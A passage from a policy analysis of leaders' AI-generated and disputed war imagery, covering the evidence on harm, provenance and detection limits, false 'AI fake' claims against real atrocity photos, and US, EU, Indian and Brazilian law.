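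### Hate crimes after Trump's tweets

*From Hashtag to Hate Crime* (Müller and Schwarz, 2022) provides the best-known evidence that a leader's posts can lead to violence. Müller and Schwarz first compared US counties with different levels of Twitter use. A simple comparison would be misleading because counties with many Twitter users differ from others in many ways. They therefore looked for a cause of higher Twitter use that was unrelated to hate crime, and used the 2007 South by Southwest festival in Texas, where Twitter first became popular.

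Counties where followers of the festival had joined Twitter that month later had more Twitter users. Müller and Schwarz estimated that anti-Muslim hate crimes rose 32% more around Trump's 2016 campaign in counties where Twitter use was one standard deviation higher. These counties had shown no such trend before the campaign. This part of the study covers Twitter as a whole, so it cannot show that Trump's own tweets were responsible.

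Müller and Schwarz used Trump's golf outings in 2017 to study how his tweets affected hate crime. Trump tweeted about as often on days when he played golf as on other days, but he tweeted about Muslims roughly twice as often. If golf affects hate crime only by changing what Trump tweets, it can serve as an instrumental variable, and any rise in hate crime after golf days must come from the tweets. They found that hate crimes rose two days after golf days. A one-standard-deviation increase in tweets about Muslims was associated with about 50% more anti-Muslim hate crimes, mainly vandalism.

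Müller and Schwarz rightly call this part of their analysis suggestive. It covers a single year, in which they counted only 34 negative tweets about Muslims. The plausible effects range from an increase in hate crimes of about 10% to roughly a tripling. A direct comparison of tweets and hate crimes, without the golf data, gives an increase of only about 2%, which could be due to chance. Müller and Schwarz suggest that Trump may have tweeted about Muslims when hostility was otherwise low, which would hide part of the effect, but the large gap between the two estimates is also a reason for caution.

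The method also fails if golf days differed in some other way that affected hate crime. Müller and Schwarz accounted for the day of the week, holidays, terrorist attacks, Google searches and television coverage, and the result held, but they acknowledge that they cannot completely rule out other explanations. The FBI's figures also miss many hate crimes because victims or the police do not report them.

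The study offers some evidence that a leader's message spreads through followers and cable news. On days when Trump tweeted more about Muslims, his followers wrote more of their own tweets about them, and cable news mentioned them more. The link to news coverage was strongest for Fox News and uncertain for CNN and MSNBC. A label on the original post would not have reached people who only heard about it on television.

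Studies of false beliefs generally find weaker effects. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* notes that political misinformation makes up a tiny part of what people see on social media, and that an early study of the 2016 election found no clear link between Facebook use and political misperceptions. These averages cover all users and all posts, so they could be correct even if a president's false report of an attack deceived many people for a few hours.

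### The liar's dividend

Five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults tested whether politicians benefit from calling a true story fake. Researchers presented real scandals involving politicians, then a statement in which the politician dismissed the story as misinformation or a deepfake. The researchers reported in Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes* that in one experiment, 44% of people who read only about the scandal said they did not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who also read the false denial.

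The denial worked even on people from the opposing party. But when participants watched a video of the scandal, the researchers mostly found no benefit from denying it. A fact-check could also cancel out the politician's gain.

The result for video may no longer hold, because it was published before leaders began regularly sharing realistic AI video in 2025. *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) found that politicians may be able to discredit genuine recordings by calling them fake. The two results may not conflict, since the experiments used different scandals and took place at different times. People have more reason to believe such a denial now that they often see convincing fakes.

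The experiments concerned politicians' personal reputations. When a government denies that footage of a bombed school is real, viewers may have no earlier opinion about the footage and no way to check it. The denial could do more damage than in a domestic scandal, or it could fail because reporters and relatives of the dead provide other evidence.

### A labeled video from a leader during a crisis

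None of the label experiments described above tested the kind of post in dispute, a labelled AI-generated video that a sitting leader publishes during a crisis. The experiments on belief mostly used still images from ordinary accounts. Clark and Lewandowsky used video, but it showed a confession rather than a military attack. Participants also had no reason to act on what they saw, whereas someone near Kharg Island would have had to decide whether to flee.

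A leader's authority could weaken or strengthen the effect of an AI label. Viewers might ignore a label on a president's video of an air strike because they assume he knows whether his forces have attacked. His supporters might see the label as political bias and believe him more. But the label could also work better than it does on an unknown account's video, because people would be surprised that a president had published a fake and look for other reports.

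Platforms could answer some of these questions with their own data. Meta could randomly vary the wording of labels on politicians' less dangerous AI posts and measure how many people shared the posts under each wording. But it could not reasonably withhold a warning from half the people who saw a false report of a bombing. For posts that dangerous, researchers could compare how quickly people shared them just before and just after the label appeared, and survey viewers about what they believed. Meta or X would need to release the time each label was added and the number of views and shares before and after it.

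## Telling synthetic from authentic images of war and atrocity in time

Any rule that removes, labels or reduces the reach of synthetic media depends on a finding that AI made the content. Supporters of stricter rules need that finding to be reliable, and supporters of labels need it early. People who would leave everything up also need it if viewers are to know that a leader has posted a fake.

There is often little time to identify a synthetic image before it spreads. During the 2026 Iran war, an X account posted an AI video of Dubai's Burj Khalifa skyscraper collapsing. Chopra (2026) reported in the AFP news agency article *What's real anymore?* that the video had 10 million views after 20 hours and still no Community Note. A note appeared a few hours later, when the video had more than 12 million views.

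A platform can check an image's file for provenance data, run software that looks for signs of AI generation, or have people check the image against other evidence.

### Provenance data

Under the C2PA standard, a camera or AI tool adds a manifest to each file it saves. The manifest records what made the file, when, and how anyone edited it. The camera or tool also calculates a hash, a short code derived from the content, and signs the manifest with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone can later take a few seconds to recalculate the hash and check the signature against a list of trusted signers. If someone has changed the picture or the record since signing, the check should fail.

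A valid signature shows who signed a file, but not that its content is true. A ministry could sign a real photograph and give it a false caption. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a security analysis, notes that C2PA "was not designed to determine authenticity" and that its check for tampering skips parts of the file. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about truth in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, although they work for Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA.

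The more common problem is that the data disappears. Screenshots don't preserve it, and many platforms remove it. In October 2025 a reporter uploaded a video made with OpenAI's Sora to eight platforms, including X, for The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). The original file carried C2PA data that named OpenAI, but all eight platforms stripped it. Only YouTube told viewers that the clip was altered or synthetic, in a description they had to click to read.

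The online publication Indicator ran a larger test that month. It published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labeled 169 of them, about a third. An Adobe official who helps lead C2PA said many platforms read the data but sometimes use it only internally. When Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos, LinkedIn and Pinterest each labeled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labeled 15 of 105 images.

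These figures probably overstate how well the system would handle a government's fake. Indicator used tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI, companies that have promised to mark their output, but a propaganda office can use an open-source model that adds no marker.

Invisible watermarks are harder to lose than C2PA data. An AI tool makes tiny changes to the pixels or sound, and a matching decoder can find the pattern even in a compressed or cropped file. Google's SynthID works this way. Young and colleagues recommend putting an identifier in the watermark so that a platform can retrieve a stripped manifest. But skilled attackers can remove watermarks or copy them onto authentic pictures.

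They also describe an attack that needs no technical skill. Someone feeds an authentic photograph into an AI generator, gets a near-identical synthetic copy, and uses the correct finding that the copy is synthetic to cast doubt on the original. Only a signature on the original file protects reliably against such a claim, and few pictures have one. In mid-2026 the press standards body IPTC found C2PA data in 15 of 6,845 sampled images, or 0.22% (*C2PA content credentials*, 2026), so a missing manifest is almost no evidence of whether a picture is real.

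### Automated detectors

Detectors work on files that carry no marker. Developers train them on large sets of real and synthetic images to pick up statistical traces of AI generation. The software scores each new image and flags those above a threshold the operator sets. Other detectors check whether a speaker's lips match the sound, or compare a video of a politician with verified recordings. Detection usually takes seconds or minutes.

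Young and colleagues estimate that good proprietary detectors could be about 95% accurate when the generator is known and nobody has tried to evade detection. They cite research in which attacks reduced the share of deepfakes that some detectors caught to below 70%, and in some cases below 30%. They also warn that people will trust a very good detector more, so the fakes it misses could do more damage.

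Accuracy is much lower on fakes that have circulated. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images, many of them shared as evidence of real events, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. Ten specialized image detectors caught 28% of the fakes on average and wrongly flagged 12% of the photographs. General-purpose AI models that can read images did better. The best, Gemini 3.8 Flash, caught 60% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 1.6% of the photographs.

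One detector averaged 95% on eight older tests, on a measure that weights fakes and photographs equally. It scored 61% on this test, where guessing would give 50%. For 37% of the fakes, at least three quarters of the 24 systems classified the image as real.

Small edits were especially hard to detect. Yu and colleagues used 20 pairs of pictures, each made up of an original and an edited version, and most systems classified both pictures as real in 17 of the pairs. In one pair, someone had removed two parked vehicles from a photograph to make it look as if a fire hazard had been cleared, and no system classified both versions correctly.

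The general-purpose models relied partly on clues outside the scene. One identified a fake picture of the Hollywood sign burning on the basis that the sign had survived the fire. When Yu and colleagues cropped out captions and watermarks, these models detected fewer fakes. Knowledge of past events would not help with a leader's report of an attack minutes earlier. Fact-checkers had also already exposed many of the test images, so the models may have been trained on some of them. Yu and colleagues tested only still images, but the leaders' posts that most resemble battlefield evidence, such as the Kharg Island clip, are often videos.

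*Detecting AI-Generated Content on Social Media with Multi-modal Language Models* (2026) describes a detector that a social platform ran on every post with more than 500 views, which amounted to millions of posts a day. It was 86% accurate on a public test set. The platform used the results to demote accounts that posted too much AI content, but exempted creators with high engagement, who would probably have included a president. The trial found small gains in views and sessions for some groups of users, but these do not show whether fewer people were deceived.

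### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate detector produces many false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose officials post 1,000 images of a conflict and 100 are synthetic. A detector that catches 95% of fakes correctly flags 95 images. If it also flags 5% of the 900 authentic images, it wrongly flags another 45, so about a third of its 140 flags are wrong.

If only 20 of the 1,000 images are synthetic, the same detector flags 19 fakes and 49 authentic images, so nearly three quarters of its flags are wrong. The detector has not become worse, but it now has more authentic images to make mistakes on. The general formula is:

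share of flags that are wrong = f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + rp]

In this calculation, p is the share of images that are synthetic, r is the share of fakes the detector catches, and f is the share of authentic images it wrongly flags. The table repeats the calculation with the rates Yu and colleagues measured, but it is still an illustration because their images did not come from officials' accounts.

| Detector | Fakes per 1,000 images | Fakes caught | Fakes missed | Authentic images flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
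|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hypothetical, 95% and 5% | 100 | 95 | 5 | 45 | 32% |
| Hypothetical, 95% and 5% | 20 | 19 | 1 | 49 | 72% |
| Best general-purpose model | 100 | 60 | 40 | 14 | 19% |
| Best general-purpose model | 20 | 12 | 8 | 15 | 56% |
| Average specialized detector | 100 | 28 | 72 | 104 | 79% |
| Average specialized detector | 20 | 6 | 14 | 114 | 95% |

Nobody knows what share of officials' war images are fake. In an analysis of X's data for Brookings (2026), 7% to 8% of proposed Community Notes mentioned AI in early 2026, up from 1.5% around the 2024 US election. Between a fifth and a quarter of the more than 500 false claims that AFP debunked in the war's first weeks involved AI. Both figures come from posts that people already doubted, so the share among all war images is probably lower. The share also varies by account. About 6% of Trump's posts with images or video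 in early 2026 used AI, and many of those were obvious fantasies.

An operator can reduce false alarms by raising the score needed for a flag, but the detector then misses more fakes. Two detectors often miss the same images, which limits the benefit of using both. It is therefore better to send a leader's flagged post to a human reviewer than to remove it automatically.

### Human verification

People are bad at telling real images from AI-generated ones by looking at the picture alone. In Pavão (2025), *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, 165 people sorted difficult portraits and other images into real and AI-generated, and they were right 54% of the time. A Reddit community devoted to the question did better, correctly classifying 72.3% of 285 posts, according to *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026). But it labeled 55 real posts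 as AI and missed only 24 fakes. People who expect AI everywhere will also mistake authentic pictures of war for AI-generated ones.

Professional verifiers mostly look for evidence outside the picture. They run a reverse image search to find the earliest copy and try to identify who took it. They compare buildings, road signs and hills with maps and satellite images to work out where the picture was taken, and use the direction and length of shadows to estimate the time of day. They then look for other recordings of the same event, because a large explosion in a city usually has more than one witness.

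In *Social media feeds are awash with Iran war misinformation*, Tuquero (2026) used this approach on a video that supposedly showed Iran sinking the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln. The lines on the deck did not match those in photographs of the real ship, and no credible report confirmed the sinking. Platform staff could do the same work, but it takes hours or days, and sometimes longer when a government has cut off the internet. Experts may also never agree, as with the 2025 video of the Borhan Street strike, which was a recording of a security camera's screen and had no metadata.

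### Authentic evidence dismissed as fake

On March 2, 2026, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, posted an aerial photograph of small graves on X. He wrote that workers were digging them for more than 160 girls killed in the bombing of a school in Minab. Opposition accounts in the diaspora called the photograph AI-generated. A lawyer in India who supports Modi's party claimed that it showed Indonesia during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the lawyer's post drew more than 600,000 views.

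Alt News (2026) traced the photograph to Araghchi's post and found that Reuters had published it on March 2, crediting Iranian sources. It then compared another picture of the burial site, from Iran's embassy in India, with Google Maps and identified the site as Minab's cemetery. Checking the source and location this way did not require an AI detector. Alt News published its findings at least two days after Araghchi's post, after the false claims had spread.

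If X had relied on a detector that wrongly flagged the photograph, its AI label would have backed people who denied the children's deaths. A newsworthiness exemption would still have left the photograph hidden behind a notice. A parent in Minab with a phone would have had less chance of getting the mistake corrected than Araghchi, who had a large audience and an embassy to support him.

Leaders can also have trouble proving that footage of them is real. On March 12, 2026, Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu gave his first press briefing since the start of the war, amid rumors that an Iranian strike had killed or injured him, according to PolitiFact. A screenshot seemed to show six fingers on his right hand, and a post that treated this as proof of AI drew nearly five million views. Thompson (2026), in *Video Does NOT Show Netanyahu With Six Fingers On His Right Hand*, explained that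 the extra "finger" was a shadow on Netanyahu's palm. The full video showed five fingers on each hand.

In replies to users, X's chatbot, Grok, nevertheless labeled the footage AI-generated and cited the six fingers, BOOM (2026) reported. Netanyahu then posted a video from a coffee shop and held up both hands. One detection tool wrongly rated that video "96.9 percent AI-generated," and skeptics shared the result, although other tools gave different results. C2PA data might have shown that Israel's press office had signed the files, but it would not have persuaded people who thought the Israeli government was hiding Netanyahu's death, because they did not trust the signer.

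The Israeli government had faced a similar dispute in October 2023, when Netanyahu's office posted photographs on X that it said showed babies murdered and burned by Hamas. Users ran one of them, showing a charred body, through a free online detector, which labeled it AI-generated. The digital forensics specialist Hany Farid examined the picture and told 404 Media that he saw no sign of AI. His finding could not by itself establish who had died or how, but the detector's mistake shifted the argument from those questions to whether the body existed.

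Palestinians have faced the same accusation. *Gaza and the rise of synthetic militarism* (Kuntsman and Stein, 2026) examines how supporters of Israel's war accused its victims of AI fakery. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) describes a case in which someone used AI to add a third leg to a photograph of an injured man at Gaza's Al Shifa Hospital. The altered copy circulated as proof that pictures of Palestinian casualties were fake, and it kept circulating after an investigator found the original.

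Some accusations come with invented technical evidence. After a strike on Niloofar Square in Tehran on March 1, 2026, an X user posted colored "heatmaps" that supposedly showed AI in photographs by Erfan Kouchari, who worked for a state-affiliated agency. Specialists consulted for *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026) thought the heatmaps themselves were fake. A second photographer recorded the same scene seconds later from another position.

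In another case, an account ran forensic software on an Instagram screenshot of a New York Times crowd photograph and called the picture fabricated in a thread that drew more than 600,000 views. Screenshot compression can produce odd patterns whether or not the original is authentic. Such posts can cause trouble for a platform even without experimental proof of the liar's dividend, because its moderators may receive thousands of user reports citing the false analysis.

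### Fabricated pictures of real killings

In January 2026, Iranian security forces killed thousands of protesters. Guards at checkpoints searched phones and detained people who had footage. WITNESS received photographs of blood on a sidewalk in Shiraz that showed only the ground, because the person taking them could not safely raise the phone. A woman in Tehran watched crews wash blood from the streets of her neighborhood but did not dare take a picture.

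In April, the pro-Israel commentator Eyal Yakoby posted an image on X of Tehran streets soaked in blood and claimed it showed the January killings. A BBC Verify journalist and the British fact-checkers at Full Fact established that it was AI-generated. Alimardani and Rigot argue that the debunked image helped the Iranian government present all documentation of the killings as suspect and foreign-made. They do not quote an official who cited this image, so how much it contributed is uncertain, but it gave the government an example of fabricated evidence to point to.

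Fakes circulated alongside the authentic photograph of the Minab graves. One AI image showed rows of bodies wrapped in white, with portraits of children. The account that seems to have posted it first later said it had shared the picture "symbolically," according to Lead Stories' *Image Of Bodies Wrapped In White Fabric Does NOT Show Mass Funeral* (2026). Full Fact reported that a British politician shared it too. An official Iranian account posted an image of a child's bloodied backpack that AFP found was very likely AI-generated, and one Reddit user commented that "the meaning is real."

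People who share such images may believe they are drawing attention to real deaths. But when fact-checkers show that the backpack image is fake, viewers have more reason to doubt the images of the graves, which came from the same government. Leaving such fakes unlabeled therefore harms victims, even when the event is real and the person posting sympathizes with them.

### Enhanced photographs and reconstructions

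Many of these pictures do not fit a simple label of "AI" or "not AI". Kouchari answered the accusations by posting his original photographs beside the edited versions. The people and their positions were the same, but he had heavily changed the light and color. Editing filters can include AI tools that confuse detectors, and phones may apply AI touch-ups without the photographer knowing. In their test, Yu and colleagues counted both AI enhancement and complete fabrication as positives, so even a correct detection would not show a viewer which had occurred.

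The amount of AI editing in a picture is a poor guide to how misleading it is. Someone can brighten an entire photograph of a bombed street without changing what it shows, or erase one military vehicle beside a hospital and change the picture's meaning. Enhancement can also mislead if the software invents a face or a badge that the camera did not record.

Reconstructions cause the reverse problem. The backpack image and the suspected fake of the Evin prison strike depicted attacks that had happened, as a documentary might with actors or animation. If a label says only that such an image is AI-generated, some viewers could conclude that the attack was invented, but without a label they could take the details as evidence. A useful notice would distinguish the event from the picture, for example by stating that reporters have confirmed the strike but that this image is an AI illustration.

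Young and colleagues recommend that verification sites show which parts of a picture someone edited and, if possible, a thumbnail of the original. That would help with Kouchari's photographs if his camera and editing software had recorded each step. It would not help with an official image that has no such record, and a platform would still need a person to write the notice about the event.

### What documentation groups ask of platforms

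Groups that collect evidence of atrocities want platforms to protect authentic recordings as well as find fakes. Alimardani and Rigot, of WITNESS and the digital human rights organization The De|Center, ask companies to build provenance data into cameras and editing tools and to stop stripping it when people upload files. They want platforms to explain how someone used AI, since real photographs now often contain AI edits, and not to overstate what detectors can do. anlen and Alimardani also suggest that photo agencies require content credentials, which would have given every newspaper and platform the history of Kouchari's photographs.

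Alimardani and Gregory also want better detectors for people in war zones. They point out that many tools work badly on compressed social media video, were not designed for the world's range of languages, and give scores that a journalist cannot interpret. A score of 73% means little to someone who does not know how often the tool is wrong or whether it can recognize the type of manipulation used.

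Witnesses can safely attach only limited provenance data to their files. Alimardani and Gregory want the data to describe how someone made a file without identifying who made it, because a government could use names, device numbers or locations to find dissidents. Apps such as ProofMode and Tella let people record evidence and control the identifying details attached to it. But C2PA's strongest guarantees require secure hardware, and Young and colleagues found that files signed offline on ordinary devices are easier to falsify. They worry that people will discredit authentic media that lacks secure provenance.

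A government press office can buy cameras that sign every picture and keep its name on the file. The person who photographed the sidewalk in Shiraz had good reason to remove anything that could identify them. If platforms treated credentials as the main test of authenticity, they would make the government's pictures look more trustworthy than those of the people documenting its killings.

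## What the law requires and who can enforce rules against a head of state

Even after a platform establishes that a president's video is fake, enforcing its rules means acting against someone whose government can sue it, tax it or shut it down. People who want stricter rules or labels for leaders' posts need an enforcer that can withstand that pressure. Others, like Merkel, want legislatures to set the rules instead. But leaders also influence legislatures, and few existing laws bind a leader who posts a fake.

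### US law mostly leaves the choice to the platform

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restrains the government, not private companies, so a platform may remove a president's post, label it or leave it up without violating anyone's right to free speech under the Constitution. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law, also protects platforms from most lawsuits over what users post and over good-faith removals. A US company can therefore adopt a presumptive exemption for leaders, a stricter rule for them, or no special rule.

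In 2021, after social media platforms suspended Trump, Florida and Texas passed must-carry laws, which forbid platforms to remove certain speakers or content. Florida barred large platforms from banning candidates for office, with fines of up to $250,000 a day when the candidate was running statewide. Texas barred them from removing, demoting or demonetizing posts because of their viewpoint. Florida's definition of censorship included attaching a notice to a post, so a must-carry law can restrict labels as well as removals.

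Two trade associations sued, and trial courts blocked both laws. The appeals courts then disagreed with each other, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024). The Eleventh Circuit kept Florida's law on hold because it interfered with the platforms' editorial judgment. The Fifth Circuit sided with Texas and held that the First Amendment did not protect content moderation.

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court set aside both rulings and sent the cases back. JURIST's *Supreme Court orders new review of Florida, Texas social media laws* (2024) explains that it did so because the associations had asked the courts to strike down the laws as a whole. Such a challenge requires a court to weigh all the ways a law might apply, but the lower courts had concentrated on feeds such as Facebook's and barely considered services such as private messaging.

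The majority nevertheless explained how the First Amendment applies to those feeds. In a passage that the legal scholar Jeff Kosseff quotes, Justice Elena Kagan wrote that it protects platforms when they "create expressive products." The Cato Institute concluded that this put much of both laws in jeopardy, but expected a final resolution to take years. A state would probably lose if it ordered Facebook to carry a president's fake video. The outcome is less certain for a feed that responds only to users' behavior and applies none of the company's own content standards, because the majority did not decide how it would treat one.

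The same protections make it hard for a state to order removals. In August 2025 a federal judge ruled against both California laws that Christopher Kohls had challenged over his parody of Kamala Harris. One required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election videos, and the judge found that it conflicted with Section 230. The other restricted the people who distributed such videos, and he held that it violated the First Amendment.

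### What officials may do with their own accounts

*Lindke v. Freed* (2024) concerned an official's power over other people's comments. James Freed, the city manager of Port Huron, Michigan, posted about both his family and his job on one Facebook page. Kevin Lindke criticized the city's response to the pandemic in the comments, and Freed deleted his comments and blocked him. The Supreme Court held unanimously that such blocking counts as government action only if the official had actual authority to speak for the government on the matter and claimed to be using that authority in the relevant posts.

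Some of Trump's Truth Social posts could meet this test, because he uses the account to announce military strikes and give orders. If he blocked someone for replying that the Kharg Island video was fake, that person might have a case. But *Lindke* does not require officials to tell the truth. It also gives nobody a claim against the platform, which may still keep or remove the official's post.

### US law on an official's own fakes

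No general federal statute bars officials from publishing deceptive AI videos or requires such videos to be labeled. The closest restriction is in spending bills, where Congress bans using federal money for unauthorized propaganda. In 2004 and 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that agencies had violated this ban by distributing ready-made television news segments without telling viewers that the government had produced them. Unlike those agencies, which concealed the source, a president who posts a fake video from his own account conceals only that the footage is fake.

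People harmed by fake media published by officials also have few remedies. If Nekima Levy Armstrong sued over the altered photograph of her arrest, a federal law would keep the government immune from claims of libel and misrepresentation. If she sued a government employee instead, another law would usually make the government the defendant if the employee was acting within the scope of the job. Presidents have absolute immunity from damages for their official acts under *Nixon v. Fitzgerald* (1982).

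State laws mainly concern elections. *Bill Targets Fraudulent AI Political Ads* (IANS, 2026) reported that 30 states had laws similar to the AI Ads Act, a federal bill that California Democrats Adam Schiff and Ro Khanna reintroduced in July 2026. The bill would ban AI-made campaign advertising that fraudulently misrepresents a candidate or political committee, even if the misrepresentation is not damaging. It might cover an advertisement that attributed invented words to Chuck Schumer during a campaign, but not a false report of an air strike.

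Other bills would protect people depicted in fakes. One that the Senate Judiciary Committee advanced in June 2026 would require platforms to remove AI-generated images of people who had not licensed them, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). The AI Impersonation Prevention Act, described by Rep. Ansari's office (2025), would prohibit using AI to impersonate federal officials with intent to mislead. It would protect a president from fakes made by other people but would not restrict fakes made by the president.

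Representatives Bill Foster, a Democrat, and Pete Sessions, a Republican, proposed the *Responsible and Ethical AI Labeling (REAL) Act* in the U.S. House in December 2025. It would forbid any federal official, including the president, to "publish, disseminate, or otherwise release" AI content without a prominent disclaimer. The disclaimer would have to state that AI was used to generate or alter the content, how, and with what technology.

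Fox Business' *Bipartisan bill would force government agencies to label AI content* describes the bill as covering official government channels, but the bill also covers personal accounts, exempting only posts there that are unrelated to the official's duties. Trump could not avoid the disclaimer on the Kharg video by calling his Truth Social account personal, because military strikes are part of his job. He might avoid it for the image of Robert De Niro in a pro-Trump shirt. The bill also covers resharing, so it would not matter whether the president's staff or a supporter had made the video.

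Enforcement is much weaker. If the president or the Comptroller General, who heads the Government Accountability Office, found a violation, the president would have to retract the post as far as possible and send a correction to the same audience. After a formal finding by the Comptroller General or an inspector general, the president would also have to give Congress and his own budget director a plan to improve compliance. The bill sets no fine, and its disciplinary measures for employees would be useless against a president. As of May 2026, Congress.wiki showed no progress on the bill since the day it was introduced.

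### The EU's duties for platforms

Article 14 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to state their restrictions in clear language and apply them diligently, objectively and proportionately, with regard for users' rights, including freedom of expression. A published newsworthiness exemption can meet that standard, but a secret one, or one that staff granted only to governments they feared, would be hard to reconcile with it. When a platform restricts a post, it must also give the user reasons and allow an appeal.

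Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess systemic risks, including risks to elections, public debate and public security, and take reasonable measures to reduce them. The Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) note that Article 35(1)(k) lists prominent marking of deceptive images, audio and video among the measures platforms may adopt. This provision applies whether or not someone used AI, so it could cover footage like the slowed video of Nancy Pelosi.

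The DSA does not specify what a platform must do with a fake posted by a head of state. Facebook could argue that a High Risk AI label was enough. But the Commission might reply that Facebook applied the label too rarely to reduce the risk. Truth Social is almost certainly too small for these extra duties, since even Trump's account there has far fewer than 45 million followers worldwide.

### Does the EU's labeling duty bind a government account?

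Under Article 50(4) of the AI Act, a separate EU law, people and organizations that use AI to make deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial. This duty has applied since August 2, 2026. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the grace period to December 2, 2026, covered only companies whose AI tools were already on the market, and only their separate duty to put machine-readable marks in the tools' output. Nobody has to label content generated before August 2.

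The law can bind a government account. Its definition of "deployers," those who use an AI system under their own authority, expressly includes public authorities. The guidelines extend the duty to deployers outside the EU who post deepfakes on the globally accessible internet. On that reading, if White House staff generated the Kharg video after August 2, the White House should have labeled it before Trump posted it on August 30. However, the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the act means.

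The definition of a deepfake covers AI-generated or altered images, audio and video that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic, even if the maker does not intend to deceive. Makers have to consider viewers who are easier to mislead, such as children and older people. The label must be visible to them without special tools.

Physically impossible scenes with no potential to mislead do not count as deepfakes. If a deepfake is evidently satirical or artistic, its maker may disclose the use of AI in a way that does not spoil the work. The European Commission gives the example of an altered image that mocks a politician's decisions. It says this lighter rule does not cover realistic Holocaust scenes shared on social media, or images of celebrities doing things they never did if the images have no satirical or fictional purpose. The ordinary labeling rule applies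 to a video that both informs and entertains, so a government could not avoid a clear label by adding a joke to a false report.

Three exceptions matter more for leaders:

- **Personal use.** The duty does not apply to someone who makes a deepfake in a purely personal, non-professional capacity. A president could try to claim this for a private account, but a post about government business is part of an occupation.
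- **Resharing.** Someone who only passes on another person's fake is not a deployer. Trump often shares memes that supporters made, and a supporter who made one as a hobby has no duty to label it either. A president can thus show a deepfake to millions without anyone having been obliged to put a visible label on it.
- **Military use.** The act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, according to its text in ETO AGORA, a collection of AI laws. A defense ministry could rely on this for a fake air strike. Vance's explanation that the Kharg post was a message to the Iranians would support a similar argument. A post on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law site, warns that the line between national security and ordinary public security is hard to draw.

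National market surveillance authorities enforce most of these duties. Fines can reach €15 million or, for a company, 3% of worldwide turnover if that is more. But under *Chapter XII* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, each member state decides how far its own public bodies can be fined. A ministry in an EU country may therefore have to label its deepfakes but face no fine if it doesn't. Fining a foreign government would be harder still, because countries generally cannot enforce penalties against one another for official acts.

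Under the AI Act, the platform that hosts the video is not responsible for the missing label, because it did not make the video. The Commission only encourages platforms to preserve labels and help users recognize AI content. The DSA could require more of a very large platform, so Facebook or TikTok is a more practical target for European regulators than the White House.

### India and Brazil

India amended its information technology rules in February 2026. Platforms must now put prominent labels on realistic synthetic media and embed lasting identifiers in the files. Large platforms must also ask users whether they used AI and check the answers with technical tools. Unlike the EU's duty on deployers, these rules apply to the platform, so it still has obligations when a minister fails to disclose the use of AI.

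The amendment also gives platforms three hours, down from 36, to obey a removal order from a court or the government. That helps if a fake is about to start a riot, but it leaves a platform little time to challenge a wrong order. Alt News needed at least two days to publish its verification of the picture of the graves in Minab. If a ministry claimed that a similar authentic picture was fake, a platform with three hours to comply would have a strong incentive to remove it.

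Indian courts have disagreed about the government's power over such disputes. In September 2024 the Bombay High Court struck down a rule that let a government unit identify false information about the government's business. A year later the Karnataka High Court rejected X's challenge to a portal that officials use to send removal demands. The executive therefore has considerable power over posts by its critics, but little reason to issue an order against its own party's video.

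Brazil gives more of this power to judges. In 2024 its electoral court banned deepfakes in campaigns and required labels on other AI-made campaign material. Under these rules, a candidate who used a deepfake could lose the candidacy or the office. The court had already penalized a national leader in 2023, when it barred Jair Bolsonaro from running for office until 2030 because, as president, he had used a televised meeting with ambassadors to make false claims about the voting system. The court could impose that penalty whether or not any platform was willing to remove his posts.

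In June 2025, Brazil's Supreme Court also expanded companies' liability for what they host. They can now be liable for many kinds of illegal content if they ignore a complaint, though a court order is still necessary in cases such as defamation. The court has also enforced its orders by blocking X throughout Brazil for more than five weeks in 2024, after the company defied orders to suspend accounts and appoint a legal representative.

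These powers also affect sitting presidents. *Meta Admits Lula Glitches, Denies Bias* (Morales, 2026) reports that Meta attributed about 70% of its measures on President Lula's accounts to court orders. An independent court can restrict a president whom a company might hesitate to confront. The danger is that judges gain great power over political speech, and Bolsonaro's supporters accuse them of using it against the right.

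### Deception during war

The law of armed conflict permits ruses of war, such as using decoys, false radio traffic and misinformation to mislead an enemy. It prohibits perfidy, which is killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by falsely inviting trust in the law's protections, for example by pretending to surrender. It also forbids threats of violence whose primary purpose is to terrorize civilians.

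AI does not change these categories. Corn (2026), in *Cognitive Warfare*, concludes that using generative AI in information operations is not unlawful in itself, but that cheap, realistic fakes make it easier to spread terror or incite unlawful violence. A fake video of a destroyed oil terminal could be a lawful ruse if it was meant to make Iranian commanders move their forces, but it would be harder to defend if its main purpose was to frighten the terminal's workers.

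The law of armed conflict governs how the parties fight. It does not require Meta to host a government's lawful ruse on Facebook, even if the defense ministry has a legitimate reason to mislead an enemy. Platforms remain free under that law to label or remove a ruse that also deceives civilians.

### What leaders can do to a company

Trump sued Facebook, Twitter and YouTube in July 2021 over his suspensions and argued that they had acted for the government. A federal judge dismissed the Twitter case in 2022 because Trump had not plausibly shown this. The legal position did not become clearly better for him, but his political position did. After he returned to office, all three companies settled:

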